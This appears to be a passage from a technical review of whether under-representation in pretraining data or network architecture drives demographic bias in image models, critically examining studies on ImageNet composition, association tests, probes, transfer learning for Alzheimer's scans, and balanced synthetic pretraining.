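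Some comparisons within a single system have fewer confounding differences. In versions of LibfaceID with residual connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer, replacing the standard loss with another tended to raise accuracy on women and lower it on men. In versions without residual connections, it tended to do the reverse. The effect of the loss therefore seems to depend on the architecture, but the versions also had different learning rates, ranging from 0.001 to 0.009 among the four main ones.

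Comparisons that ignore pretraining can also make CNNs look better than they are. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) points out that transformers often do worse than CNNs on small datasets when neither is pretrained.

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, 2026) controlled for pretraining more closely. It fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a transformer, DeiT-S, both from ImageNet weights, to distinguish real faces from printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. The training data included African and East Asian faces but no Central Asian ones. ResNet-18 wrongly rejected 10.44% of real Central Asian faces, while DeiT-S wrongly rejected 2.89%.

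Much of that difference may come from the threshold. ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.9987, so it ranked real faces above fake ones almost perfectly. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, its error rate was 1.90%, compared with 0.86% for DeiT-S. The transformer was still better, but a different threshold would have removed most of ResNet-18's wrongful rejections without changing the architecture.

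Ntung and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer from scratch. It rejected only 2.04% of the real Central Asian faces, fewer than the pretrained DeiT-S, so the transformers' advantage on this group did not depend on pretraining. Yet the small transformer's average error rate was higher than that of DeiT-S on African faces (1.35% versus 0.66%) and lower on East Asian faces (0.41% versus 0.53%). The small transformer was also unstable. Restarting its training could lower its overall accuracy from 96.5% to about 92%, a larger change than any of these gaps between groups.

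### The missing factorial experiment

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could compare the effects of architecture and under-representation in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain two architectures separately on each of two datasets of 100,000 images, one with 50,000 images from group B and the other with 5,000. They would then fine-tune all four networks on identical, balanced target data and measure the disparity between groups. They would measure it after fine-tuning because Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP models that did better on lighter-skinned people before adaptation did not necessarily do so afterwards.

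A third dataset, with 5,000 images from each group, would help to separate the effect of group B's small share from the effect of its small number of images. Group B would have as many images as in the skewed dataset, but they would make up 50% of the data instead of 5%. The researchers would also need to tune the learning rate equally thoroughly for both architectures, and to test each one with fixed features and with full fine-tuning.

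Each combination needs several seeds, particularly if the aim is to measure the interaction. If disparity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of *s*, and each cell of a two-by-two table has *n* runs, then

standard error of an average effect = *s*/√*n*

standard error of the interaction = 2*s*/√*n*.

With a standard deviation between runs of *s* = 1 point and five runs per cell, the standard error is about 0.45 points for the average effect of the data or the architecture and 0.89 points for their interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects therefore takes four times as many runs. Three datasets, two architectures and five seeds would require pretraining 30 networks.

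Several studies use parts of this design. Salman and colleagues repeated their yellow-square test with several architectures, but the square is a planted cue, not a rare group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each group's share of the fine-tuning data but not of the pretraining data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained language models on each of two datasets, using three seeds. It aimed to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, so it treated each model's architecture and pretraining data as a single unit.

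The closest study is a second part of the work by Lotfinia and colleagues. They pretrained 12 models on chest X-rays, one for each combination of two transformers of different sizes, two datasets and three training objectives. One objective used disease labels, another used the text of medical reports, and the third used neither. The first dataset had 180,300 X-rays in their natural racial proportions. The second had 5,576 from each of five racial categories, because the smallest category had only that many. Balancing raised that category's share from 3% to 20% without changing its number of images.

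The researchers then froze each network and trained a last layer for each of the 13 findings. The racial difference in false positive rate changed significantly between the natural and balanced datasets in 15 of 78 comparisons, rising in seven and falling in eight. Switching the training objective had a clearer effect, changing the difference by a median of 4.1 percentage points, compared with a median range of 1.3 points across three seeds of the same objective. No change in data or objective significantly altered the racial difference in AUC.

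These results suggest that racial balance in pretraining had no consistent benefit here, but dataset size confounds the comparison. The balanced dataset was less than a sixth the size of the natural one, so the networks trained on it also took far fewer steps. All 12 runs started from DINOv3, a public network already pretrained on general images, which may have supplied most of the useful features for every group. The study included no CNNs or full fine-tuning. Lotfinia and colleagues compared datasets and objectives but not the two transformers, so they did not report the effect of architecture or its interaction with the pretraining data.

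## Audits of the features in public pretrained networks

Pretraining 30 networks takes a lot of computation, but anyone can download a released network and audit it without retraining it. The auditor runs labelled photographs through the network and compares either the accuracy of its predictions or its features across groups. An association test measures which kinds of image have similar features. A probe is a simple classifier used to test whether the group can be identified from the features alone.

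An audit can show that a network treats groups differently, but not why. The cause could be the training images, the loss function, the architecture or the auditor's test photographs. To trace a difference to a group's rarity, the auditor would need a second network that differed only in that group's share of the pretraining data, and developers do not normally release such pairs. Auditors can still document which people and objects are rare in the pretraining data, and check whether networks do worse on them.

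### The make-up of ImageNet

ImageNet does not record where its photographs come from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to infer the country of some images in the full 14-million-image collection. About 45% of these images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. *Classification for everyone* (2023) used Flickr location data for 50,249 images and also found that most came from North America and Europe. Images with a traceable location may not be typical of the rest, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

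In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) ran a face detector over the 1.28 million training images in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which developers use for pretraining. They then used other trained models to estimate each person's gender and age. Of these faces, 41.62% appeared female and 1.71% appeared to be over 60. Males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%.

Women's true share may be higher, because the gender model was less accurate on women. On a test set balanced by gender and skin type, it classified every man correctly but only 83.57% of women. If its error rates were the same on ImageNet, a measured share of 41.6% would mean a true share of about 50%. Its error rates on another test set would put the true share at about 44%. The model was least reliable on darker-skinned women, with only 69% accuracy, and they are a group that this kind of audit would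 particularly want to count.

The best-known figure for skin colour comes from *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), for which human annotators labelled 100 images from each of 139 categories of people in the full ImageNet. Dark skin accounted for 6.2% on average. However, the 1,000-class version has only three categories of people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver). Most people in it appear incidentally, beside the object or animal that the label names, and their skin colours may be distributed differently.

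In ImageNet, gender is also correlated with label and age. Dulhanty and Wong estimate that 88% of the faces in pictures of golden retrievers are female and 92% of those in pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, are male. *Large image datasets* (2020) puts the average age at 33.2 for men and 25.6 for women. If an audit finds that an ImageNet network treats men and women differently, these correlations are as plausible a cause as women's share of the images.

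### Accuracy by country and household income

Shankar and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-trained Inception V3, a CNN, on photographs that people in Hyderabad, India, chose to represent their communities. The network was much less likely to recognise bridegrooms in these photographs than in the standard test set, and often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. This fits the hypothesis that a network poorly learns the forms of a class that are rare in its training data. But the Indian photographs came from a different source than the test set, so geography may not be the only difference.

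DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, ran a larger audit with Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs that Wang and Russakovsky later used to test fine-tuning. They tested five commercial image-recognition services and a ResNet-101 CNN trained on the public Tencent ML Images dataset, using 20,455 images of 117 kinds of object or scene from 264 homes in 54 countries. People judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the label.

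Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Each income bracket had about 2,370 images, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance, although images from the same home are not independent.

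Country and income are correlated, so DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 2,221 images from India. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that country alone does not explain the gap. They also mapped the origins of ImageNet and two other large datasets and found few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They suggest that the gap also arises because most datasets began with searches for English words. A search for "wedding" in Hindi finds visibly different pictures from a search in English.

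These results do not link the accuracy gap to ImageNet in particular, because the ResNet-101 was trained on another dataset and the audit did not examine the commercial services' training data. Some of the gap may also come from Dollar Street's labels, which can describe what an object is for instead of what it is. In a photo from a poorer home, for example, the label "refrigerator" may refer to a pot used to keep things cool, so a system that correctly answered "pot" might still be marked wrong.

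Later researchers have added annotations that could help separate these causes. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared 14,000 Dollar Street images with typical examples of each class and recorded differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) labels each image with the object's function and its ordinary name, so a straw mat labelled "bed" is also labelled "straw mat". With both labels, an auditor can distinguish a network that fails to recognise the mat from one that recognises it but does not call it a bed.

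### Early tests of associations

Accuracy audits test a network's predictions, but developers who fine-tune a network usually discard its last layer, which produces them. Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested the features directly in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". They replaced reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors.

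Suppose *X* is a set of flower pictures, *Y* a set of insect pictures, *A* a set of pleasant pictures and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. For each flower or insect picture *w*, the test calculates

*s*(*w*) = (mean cosine between *w* and *A*) − (mean cosine between *w* and *B*).

The effect size is then

*d* = (mean *s* over *X* − mean *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together).

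If *s* averages 0.2 for flowers and −0.1 for insects, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then *d* is 1.5. The test repeatedly shuffles the flower and insect labels among the pictures to check whether chance could produce such a result.

Steed and Caliskan tested two networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels, the CNN SimCLRv2 and the transformer iGPT. In 8 of 15 tests, at least one network had a significant association in the same direction as people's. Both networks associated men with careers and women with family, and both associated Black people with weapons and White people with tools.

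The significance threshold was lenient, at *p* < 0.1. With two independent networks, chance alone would produce at least one positive result in about 19% of tests, or roughly three of the 15. Two of the eight positive results came from different versions of the weapons test. Some sets of pictures were very small. The test of race and pleasantness had only six pictures per group, so its lack of a significant result in either network is weak evidence that no association existed.

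### Same data, different associations

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases*, applied 39 association tests to 11 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet without labels but on different tasks. One had learned to predict how far an image had been rotated. At *p* < 0.01, its final features had no significant associations, while those of networks trained with contrastive methods such as SimCLR had between 8 and 12.

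The make-up of ImageNet was the same for every network, so it cannot explain these differences. The training task is a likely cause, but the networks also differed in other settings, including the number of passes through the data, which ranged from 70 to 440. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the number of associations, as one of the least accurate networks had one of the highest counts.

Sirotkin and colleagues also found many associations in untrained networks with random weights. To find out why, they retested 13 of these associations after randomly shuffling the pixels in the pictures of the two target concepts. This destroyed the shapes and most of the textures but kept the pixel values, and 11 of the 13 associations remained. Pleasant pictures tend to be brighter than unpleasant ones, and photographs of light skin tend to be brighter than those of dark skin, so a network can give pleasant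 pictures and photographs of light skin similar features without having learned anything about people.

Brightness might also explain why Steed and Caliskan found a strong association between lighter skin and pleasantness in iGPT (*d* = 1.26) but not in SimCLRv2 (*d* = −0.19). SimCLRv2's training randomly distorts the colours of images, which may make its features less sensitive to brightness. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful control for any association test.

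### Telling 126 groups of faces apart

Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, used probes to study combinations of age, race and gender in three CNNs pretrained on ImageNet (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3). They used face photographs from FairFace, divided into 126 groups by seven racial categories, nine age brackets and two genders. Each probe was a linear classifier trained to identify a face's group from the output of a selected layer, using up to 128 images per group, with a tenth of them set aside for validation.

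In the middle layers, the probes identified the groups well on their training images but much worse on validation images. Krug and Stober conclude that the networks encode bias, though not in a form general enough for a linear classifier to separate the groups reliably.

The high training accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The ResNet50 layer examined most closely has 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 values, or about 100,000 numbers per image, while the probe had at most about 14,500 training images. A linear classifier with so many more inputs than examples can usually fit almost any labels, even random ones. The validation accuracy is more informative, but each group had at most 13 validation images. Some groups had fewer, because FairFace has only 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70.

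Krug and Stober also averaged each layer's output over all the images in a group and compared the averages visually. Age made the most difference in all three networks, and the youngest and oldest faces stood out most. The averages for men and women differed mainly between ages 10 and 59. Racial differences were less pronounced, and the averages for Latino, White, Indian and Middle Eastern faces were often similar.

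Older people are also one of the rarest groups in ImageNet, at 1.71% of faces by Dulhanty and Wong's estimate. The networks evidently computed distinctive features for them anyway. Wrinkles are a kind of texture, and a network can learn about texture from many other objects. But a network that can tell old faces from young ones may still be poor at telling old faces apart, or at recognising a disease equally well in both age groups. A probe also shows only that the features contain information about the attribute, not that a later classifier will use it.

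Krug and Stober compared three CNN architectures to identify biases that come from the data. All three networks responded strongly to age, but all were trained on ImageNet and tested only on images of faces. The similarity could therefore come from ImageNet, from something common to CNNs, or from how much faces change with age. Krug and Stober plan to test vision transformers and networks trained on other datasets.

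### Do biased features predict biased results?

The study of CLIP by Ramos and colleagues is one of the few to measure bias both before and after adaptation. It found no significant correlation between the two in ten models. Before adaptation, the researchers measured how often each model ranked an image's correct caption among its top five, separately for men and women and for lighter- and darker-skinned people. Afterwards, they compared how well the models answered questions and wrote captions for the same groups. A model that performed better for one group before adaptation did not consistently do so afterwards.

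Their results also suggest that a single audit may not measure a model's bias reliably. They divided a set of photographs by content and ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias within each part. The ranking on images with watermarks correlated moderately (0.59) with the ranking on the whole set, but the correlation was −0.01 for sports images and −0.12 for pictures of guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on the guitar pictures. Some of these differences may be noise, since a part could contain as few as 100 images.

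This instability could also explain the missing correlation, because several of Ramos and colleagues' comparisons used different photographs before and after adaptation. If a model's bias changes from one set of photographs to another, the two measurements could differ even if adaptation left the bias intact. Measuring bias on the same images and task both times would avoid this problem.

Other results for models like CLIP suggest a closer connection when the features stay the same. Ramos and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues, who found that CLIP's biases affect tasks for which it needs no further training. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports the two relationships in its title for models that connect images and text. However, a correlation with performance does not establish a correlation with bias after fine-tuning.

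### Imbalance inherited from pretraining

In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of imbalance in the pretraining data from that of imbalance in the target data, using object and scene classes. They adapted CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, three public models that share a transformer architecture but were trained on different collections of images and text. They froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones.

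Before adaptation, any two of the models differed in accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points on the average class in a dataset of 365 types of scene. After adaptation to the same long-tailed training set, they differed by only 3 to 4 points. Adaptation similarly made the CLIP models more alike in Ramos and colleagues' study. Some of the remaining difference may be chance, since two training runs of the same model would also differ.

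Chen and colleagues then tried to correct each kind of imbalance with logit adjustment, which in its simplest form subtracts the logarithm of a class's frequency from the class's score. If one class is 100 times as common as another, this lowers its score by 4.6 relative to the other's. The correction worked well for imbalance in the target data, but classes that were rare in both the target data and, by the researchers' estimate, the pretraining data still had the lowest accuracy.

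Including the estimated pretraining frequencies in the training loss did not solve the problem. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on the classes with the fewest target images was 72.0%, compared with 73.3% when Chen and colleagues corrected only for the target data. The choice of correction also made little difference to the features. When the researchers classified scene images by comparing the images' features with those of labelled images, accuracy was between 45.8% and 46.0% whichever correction they had used in training. They conclude that imbalance inherited from pretraining matters more than imbalance in the target data and is harder to remove.

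That conclusion depends on an estimate, because the researchers could not count how often each class appeared in the pretraining data. They estimated the frequencies by finding those that best corrected the unadapted model's scores on labelled validation images. A class gets a low estimate when the model scores it too low, which may happen because the class is rare, hard to recognise or ambiguously named. It is therefore unsurprising that the unadapted model does badly on these classes. The weakness that remains after adaptation is more informative, but it does not establish that rarity was the original cause.

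Freezing the original weights probably also helped preserve the inherited weaknesses, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and Russakovsky, who retrained every layer of a CNN, found that changes to the target data could greatly reduce bias. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on rare classes, while Wang and Russakovsky mostly measured gaps between groups, so the two studies' conclusions do not directly conflict.

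The next table shows how far this evidence applies to CNNs.

| Study | Networks | Architecture | Training added by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | Inception V3 | CNN | None |
| DeVries and colleagues | ResNet-101 and five commercial services | CNN; services' designs not given | None |
| Steed and Caliskan | SimCLRv2 and iGPT | CNN and transformer | None |
| Sirotkin and colleagues | Versions of ResNet-50 | CNN | None |
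| Krug and Stober | VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 | CNN | Linear probes |
| Ramos and colleagues | Ten CLIP models | Transformer | Small network linking CLIP to a language model |
| Chen and colleagues | CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | Transformer | Small number of added weights |

The audits of CNNs examine only the pretrained network, while the two studies that also covered adaptation used transformers with frozen weights. Their results may apply to a CNN with fixed features, although matching a language model is a very different task from training a new last layer. They provide little evidence about full fine-tuning, which can change the features that an audit measures.

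## Comparisons of pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch

Researchers can measure how pretraining affects a network's results for each group by training the same architecture twice on the same target data, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. This doesn't require access to the pretraining data, and the result helps developers choose between downloading a pretrained network and training a new one. But the comparison shows only the net effect of pretraining, because a network pretrained on ImageNet starts with whatever biases it learned there as well as much better general features than random weights provide.

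### How pretraining can help both groups and widen the gap

Suppose that group B has a higher error rate than group A under both starting points. The difference that pretraining makes to the gap is

change in gap = (fall in A's error) − (fall in B's error).

The gap therefore widens whenever pretraining helps A more than B, even if it helps both. Suppose networks trained from scratch have error rates of 20% on A and 30% on B. If pretraining lowers these to 8% and 22%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 14. If it lowers them to 10% and 18%, the gap shrinks to 8 points, but B's error rate rises from 1.5 times A's to 1.8 times.

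Pretraining can transfer bias even when the error gap between A and B stays the same. For example, general features might lower A's error by 12 points and B's by 16, because B has fewer target images and so more to gain from pretraining. If poor features for B then add 4 points back to its error, both errors fall by 12 points and the gap does not change. Researchers would need a second source model with better features for B to detect those 4 points.

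### Brain scans and Alzheimer's disease

Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, asked whether transfer learning can create a bias in the target task that training from scratch would not. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans of 200 people, half of whom had the disease. They used 32 two-dimensional slices from each person, or 6,400 images in total.

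The study compared a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet with two networks trained from scratch, another VGG16 and a smaller CNN. It trained each network ten times with five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. The gap by age is the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurate five-year age groups, leaving out seven of the 13 groups because they had one person or none. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

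| Network | Accuracy | Gap by sex, points | Gap by age, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet | 92.3% | 0.95 ± 0.28 | 5.25 ± 1.98 |
| VGG16, from scratch | 91.7% | 0.34 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.17 |
| Smaller CNN, from scratch | 91.8% | 0.40 ± 0.35 | 1.35 ± 0.84 |

The three networks were almost equally accurate overall, but the pretrained one had about five times the age gap of the same architecture trained from scratch. Its sex gap was nearly three times that of the from-scratch version but still under one point, well below the 3 points that Salmani and Lewis consider noteworthy.

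Under-representation in ImageNet does not obviously explain the bias. ImageNet has few photographs of older people, but it has no brain scans, and it is unclear why a shortage of older faces would make a network misread scans of older brains. Salmani and Lewis therefore describe the bias as introduced by transfer learning rather than carried over from ImageNet.

The networks also differed in how many layers learned from the scans, because Salmani and Lewis retrained only the last three layers of the pretrained VGG16 but trained every layer of the one that started from scratch. Frozen features learned from photographs may suit the brains of some age groups less well than others, and full fine-tuning might have corrected this. They would have needed to retrain every layer of a pretrained network to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of freezing.

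A more serious problem concerns how the images were divided into training and test sets. Salmani and Lewis reimplemented a method from Hon and Khan's *Towards Alzheimer's Disease Classification through Transfer Learning* (2017). Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues found in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021) that Hon and Khan had divided the data by slice, not by person. With 32 slices per person and a fifth of all slices in the test set, each person has an average of about 26 slices in the training set. A network can then do well by matching a test slice to training slices from the same brain and assigning the same label, without learning anything about the disease.

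To measure the effect, Yagis and colleagues trained two versions of VGG16 on scans of 200 people from the same collection. Both were about 66% accurate when all of a person's slices were in either the training set or the test set, and 94% and 97% accurate when one person's slices could be in both. With random labels, which no network can predict for a new person, they still reached about 95% when the slices were split without regard to person. *Convolution Neural Networks and Self-Attention Learners for Alzheimer Dementia Diagnosis* also kept each person's slices together, and reports accuracies of roughly 67% to 71% for several CNNs on these scans.

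Salmani and Lewis do not specify how they divided the slices, but accuracies of about 92% suggest that they followed Hon and Khan. If so, their age gap mainly reflects how well each network recognised people from its training data, and may not carry over to new patients. Other studies have the same problem. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that studies using CNNs on such images seldom reported dividing them by person.

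The networks trained from scratch also have puzzlingly small gaps. Even if age had no effect and a network's errors fell at random among the 6,400 slices, the best and worst of six equally large age groups would typically differ by about two points. The VGG16 trained from scratch had a gap half that size. One possible reason is that the group accuracies include training images, since Salmani and Lewis describe splitting the entire dataset by sex and age. A VGG16 with every layer trainable can fit those images almost perfectly, which would shrink all its gaps.

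It is also unclear whether training from scratch reliably works as well as transfer here. Hon and Khan reported 92.3% for their pretrained VGG16 but 74.1% for the one trained from scratch. They trained for 100 epochs and Salmani and Lewis for 150, which might account for some of the difference.

Salmani and Lewis found that the gaps were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009). Their test treats the ten training runs as the sample, so it shows that the result is unlikely to come from the randomness of training, but not that it would recur with 200 other people. They do not report how many people were in each age group, and a few unusual brains could produce a 5-point gap in a small group.

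### Seven datasets with full fine-tuning

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which introduced the NH-Fair benchmark, made a broader comparison between networks that started from ImageNet weights and networks that started from random weights. It used seven datasets and the same range of training settings for both. Four of the datasets contain photographs of people, two contain photographs of skin conditions, and the last is Waterbirds. The benchmark's standard network is a ResNet-18, and the pretrained version uses full fine-tuning.

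Pretrained networks tended to be more accurate overall than networks trained from scratch, especially on smaller datasets such as Waterbirds and Fitz17k, a collection of about 17,000 skin images. Accuracy on the worse-off group also tended to rise, but the gap between groups did not consistently narrow or widen. The paper concludes that pretraining improved overall performance without harming any particular group, so it uses pretrained networks in the rest of the benchmark.

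This comparison is better evidence than the Alzheimer's study of what a developer can usually expect, because it covers more tasks and does not freeze layers in only one of the networks. It does not show that pretraining is unbiased, since a group can gain from better general features and still lose something to biased ones, as in the arithmetic above. The comparison also relies on scatter plots without a statistical test, so it cannot rule out a modest effect on the gap in either direction.

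Each dataset in NH-Fair has two groups, and the smaller one makes up at least 24% of the images. For Waterbirds, the benchmark compares only the two backgrounds, so waterbirds on land, which are very rare, are not a separate group. The results therefore provide little evidence about groups that make up 1% or 5% of the target data, which might benefit most from pretraining.

Using a simple logistic regression model and experiments on synthetic and natural data, Cohen-Wang et al. conclude that pretraining helps a network extrapolate to kinds of image missing from the target data but does not correct failures caused by biases in those data. By this reasoning, pretraining should help a group whose images look unlike the rest of the target data, but do little for a group that suffers because of a spurious correlation in them. The seven datasets probably contain both problems in different proportions,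 which is a reason to expect mixed results.

The gap sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable because NH-Fair measures the difference between two groups, while Salmani and Lewis measure age bias as the range across six. If every group's accuracy has the same amount of random error and there is no true difference, the range across six groups is on average about 2.2 times as large as the difference between two.

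### Small test groups and random seeds

*Exploring Bias in Pre-Trained CNNs*, a smaller study by dos Santos and Berton, shows that comparisons can reveal little when the groups are tiny. They used 224 images to detect Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune disorder that attacks the glands producing saliva and tears. They fine-tuned three CNNs from ImageNet weights and a fourth from RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. For comparison, they trained a simple CNN from scratch.

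Their test set had 68 images, of which eight came from men and seven from people under 40. For men, all five networks had an AUC of 50%, no better than chance. They identified every man with the disease and had an accuracy of 87.5%, or seven out of eight. These figures are consistent only if seven of the eight images showed the disease and every network classified all eight as diseased, so the result for men depends on one healthy image.

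All seven images of younger people showed the disease, so AUC cannot be calculated for that group, and a network could reach 100% accuracy on it by always predicting disease. Always predicting disease would be correct on 59 of the 68 test images, or 86.8%. This matches the accuracy of the pretrained VGG16 and ResNet50 and is slightly higher than the 85.3% of the CNN trained from scratch.

Dos Santos and Berton apparently calculated their AUCs from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so the AUCs depend on the threshold and do not measure how well the networks ranked the images. For VGG16, sensitivity was 93.2%, and the network correctly cleared four of the nine people without the disease, or 44.4%. The average of these two figures is 68.8%, which is the AUC they report.

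dos Santos and Berton conclude that pretrained networks do not consistently reduce bias. Their data cannot support a conclusion in either direction. The CNN trained from scratch also had a different architecture from the pretrained ones, and they reported only the best of several random seeds for each network, which tends to make results look better than a typical run.

Relying on one random seed is risky even with a large test set. Forde, Cooper and colleagues trained 50 copies of a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays (*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, 2021). All started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the order of the training images. For any one finding, such as a mass in the lung, the AUC varied by at most 0.023 between copies, but the difference in sensitivity between men and women varied by as much as 22.6 percentage points.

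Part of that variation probably came from the thresholds, which Forde and colleagues set separately for each copy. They included only findings with more than 50 positive test images for each sex, so the groups were small but far larger than eight. A researcher who trained one network from ImageNet weights and one from scratch could easily find a 10-point difference in the sensitivity gap and attribute it to pretraining, when another seed would have reversed it. Salmani and Lewis's ten runs protect against this mistake but don't make up for having too few patients.

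### Changing the source data

Comparing two pretrained networks avoids some of the problems of comparing a pretrained network with an untrained one, because both networks then start with useful general features. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pretrained CNNs of several sizes on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million everyday images, then fine-tuned them to read mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The largest network, pretrained on the most images, improved on a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet by 1.2 points of AUC on mammograms, the same on chest X-rays, and 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions.

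Mustafa and colleagues measured unevenness as the difference between the worst group and the average, with groups defined by breast density for mammograms, age for X-rays and skin tone for skin conditions. With five to ten runs per task, they found that this difference was not systematically related to the size of the network or its pretraining dataset, although individual groups did better or worse depending on the source model. They varied the amount and type of pretraining data but not any group's share, so their result does not rule out harm from under-representation.

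*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) reports, as an exploratory result, that adding a stage of self-supervised pretraining made performance more even across groups than supervised pretraining alone. It also suggests trying to reduce losses in particular groups by resampling the pretraining data.

Ibrahim and colleagues' work on synthetic lung scans comes close to that test, but all their DenseNet-121 networks began with ImageNet weights, so none started from scratch. Networks pretrained on demographically balanced scans scored about 0.12 higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient than those pretrained on scans matched to the skewed real data, at every amount of real fine-tuning data.

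The next table compares balanced pretraining with other uses of the same data. The scores are again Matthews coefficients.

| Training after ImageNet | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real images with balanced diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
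| 40,000 balanced synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Pretraining on the synthetic images and then fine-tuning on 585 real ones gave a worst-group score more than three times as high as training on a mixture of the synthetic images and 500 real ones. Real images made up only about 1% of the mixture, so they could do little to correct the flaws of the synthetic ones. The average score for pretraining followed by fine-tuning is 0.83 in the main results and 0.81 in the direct comparison with mixing.

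The network fine-tuned on 585 images outperformed the one trained on 58,499 real images, but it had learned indirectly from an even larger real dataset, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their image generator on another 62,829 real images from 644 patients. Their description of the data also suggests that those 62,829 images were the test set, which would favour any network pretrained on the generator's output. Neither problem explains the advantage of the balanced set over the matched one, since both sets came from the same generator.

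Balancing also removed any correlation between the diagnosis and a patient's sex or age, because every combination of the three had 2,000 images. In the matched set, which copied the real proportions, a group might have had mostly diseased or mostly healthy scans, and a network could have learned to associate that group's appearance with the diagnosis. The benefit of balancing could come from removing a spurious correlation, as in Salman and colleagues' experiment on age and gender, rather than from showing the network more images of rare groups.

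A few images can greatly change the worst-group score when groups are this lopsided. Suppose a group has 195 test images with COVID-19 and five without, and a network classifies all 195 correctly but only one of the five. Its accuracy is 98%, but its Matthews coefficient is 0.44. Classifying three more of the five correctly would raise accuracy to 99.5% and the coefficient to 0.89. A few images may similarly account for much of the difference between 0.17 and 0.52. In a separate part of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues could rank only seven of the ten groups.

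### Why the advantage of balanced pretraining lasted

Wang and Russakovsky found that some differences between source models faded with a few hundred or a few thousand fine-tuning images. The 0.12 advantage of balanced pretraining, however, remained after fine-tuning on all 58,499 images. The low learning rate used in fine-tuning is probably part of the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With 64 images per batch, balanced pretraining took about 12,500 steps at a rate of 0.0001, and fine-tuning on all the real images took about 13,700 steps at 0.00001. Fine-tuning could move the weights only about a ninth as far as pretraining.

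Adding more real images also did not change the proportions of the groups, because the fine-tuning samples all came from the same skewed dataset. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiment on everyday scenes, adding data with the same skew widened the gap between two source models.

The number of images also overstates how much new information the network received. The 58,499 real images are slices from only 588 patients, about 100 per person, and neighbouring slices look very similar. If the network were fine-tuned on the full dataset, a group that made up 1% of the patients and images would contribute about 585 images, but from only about six people.
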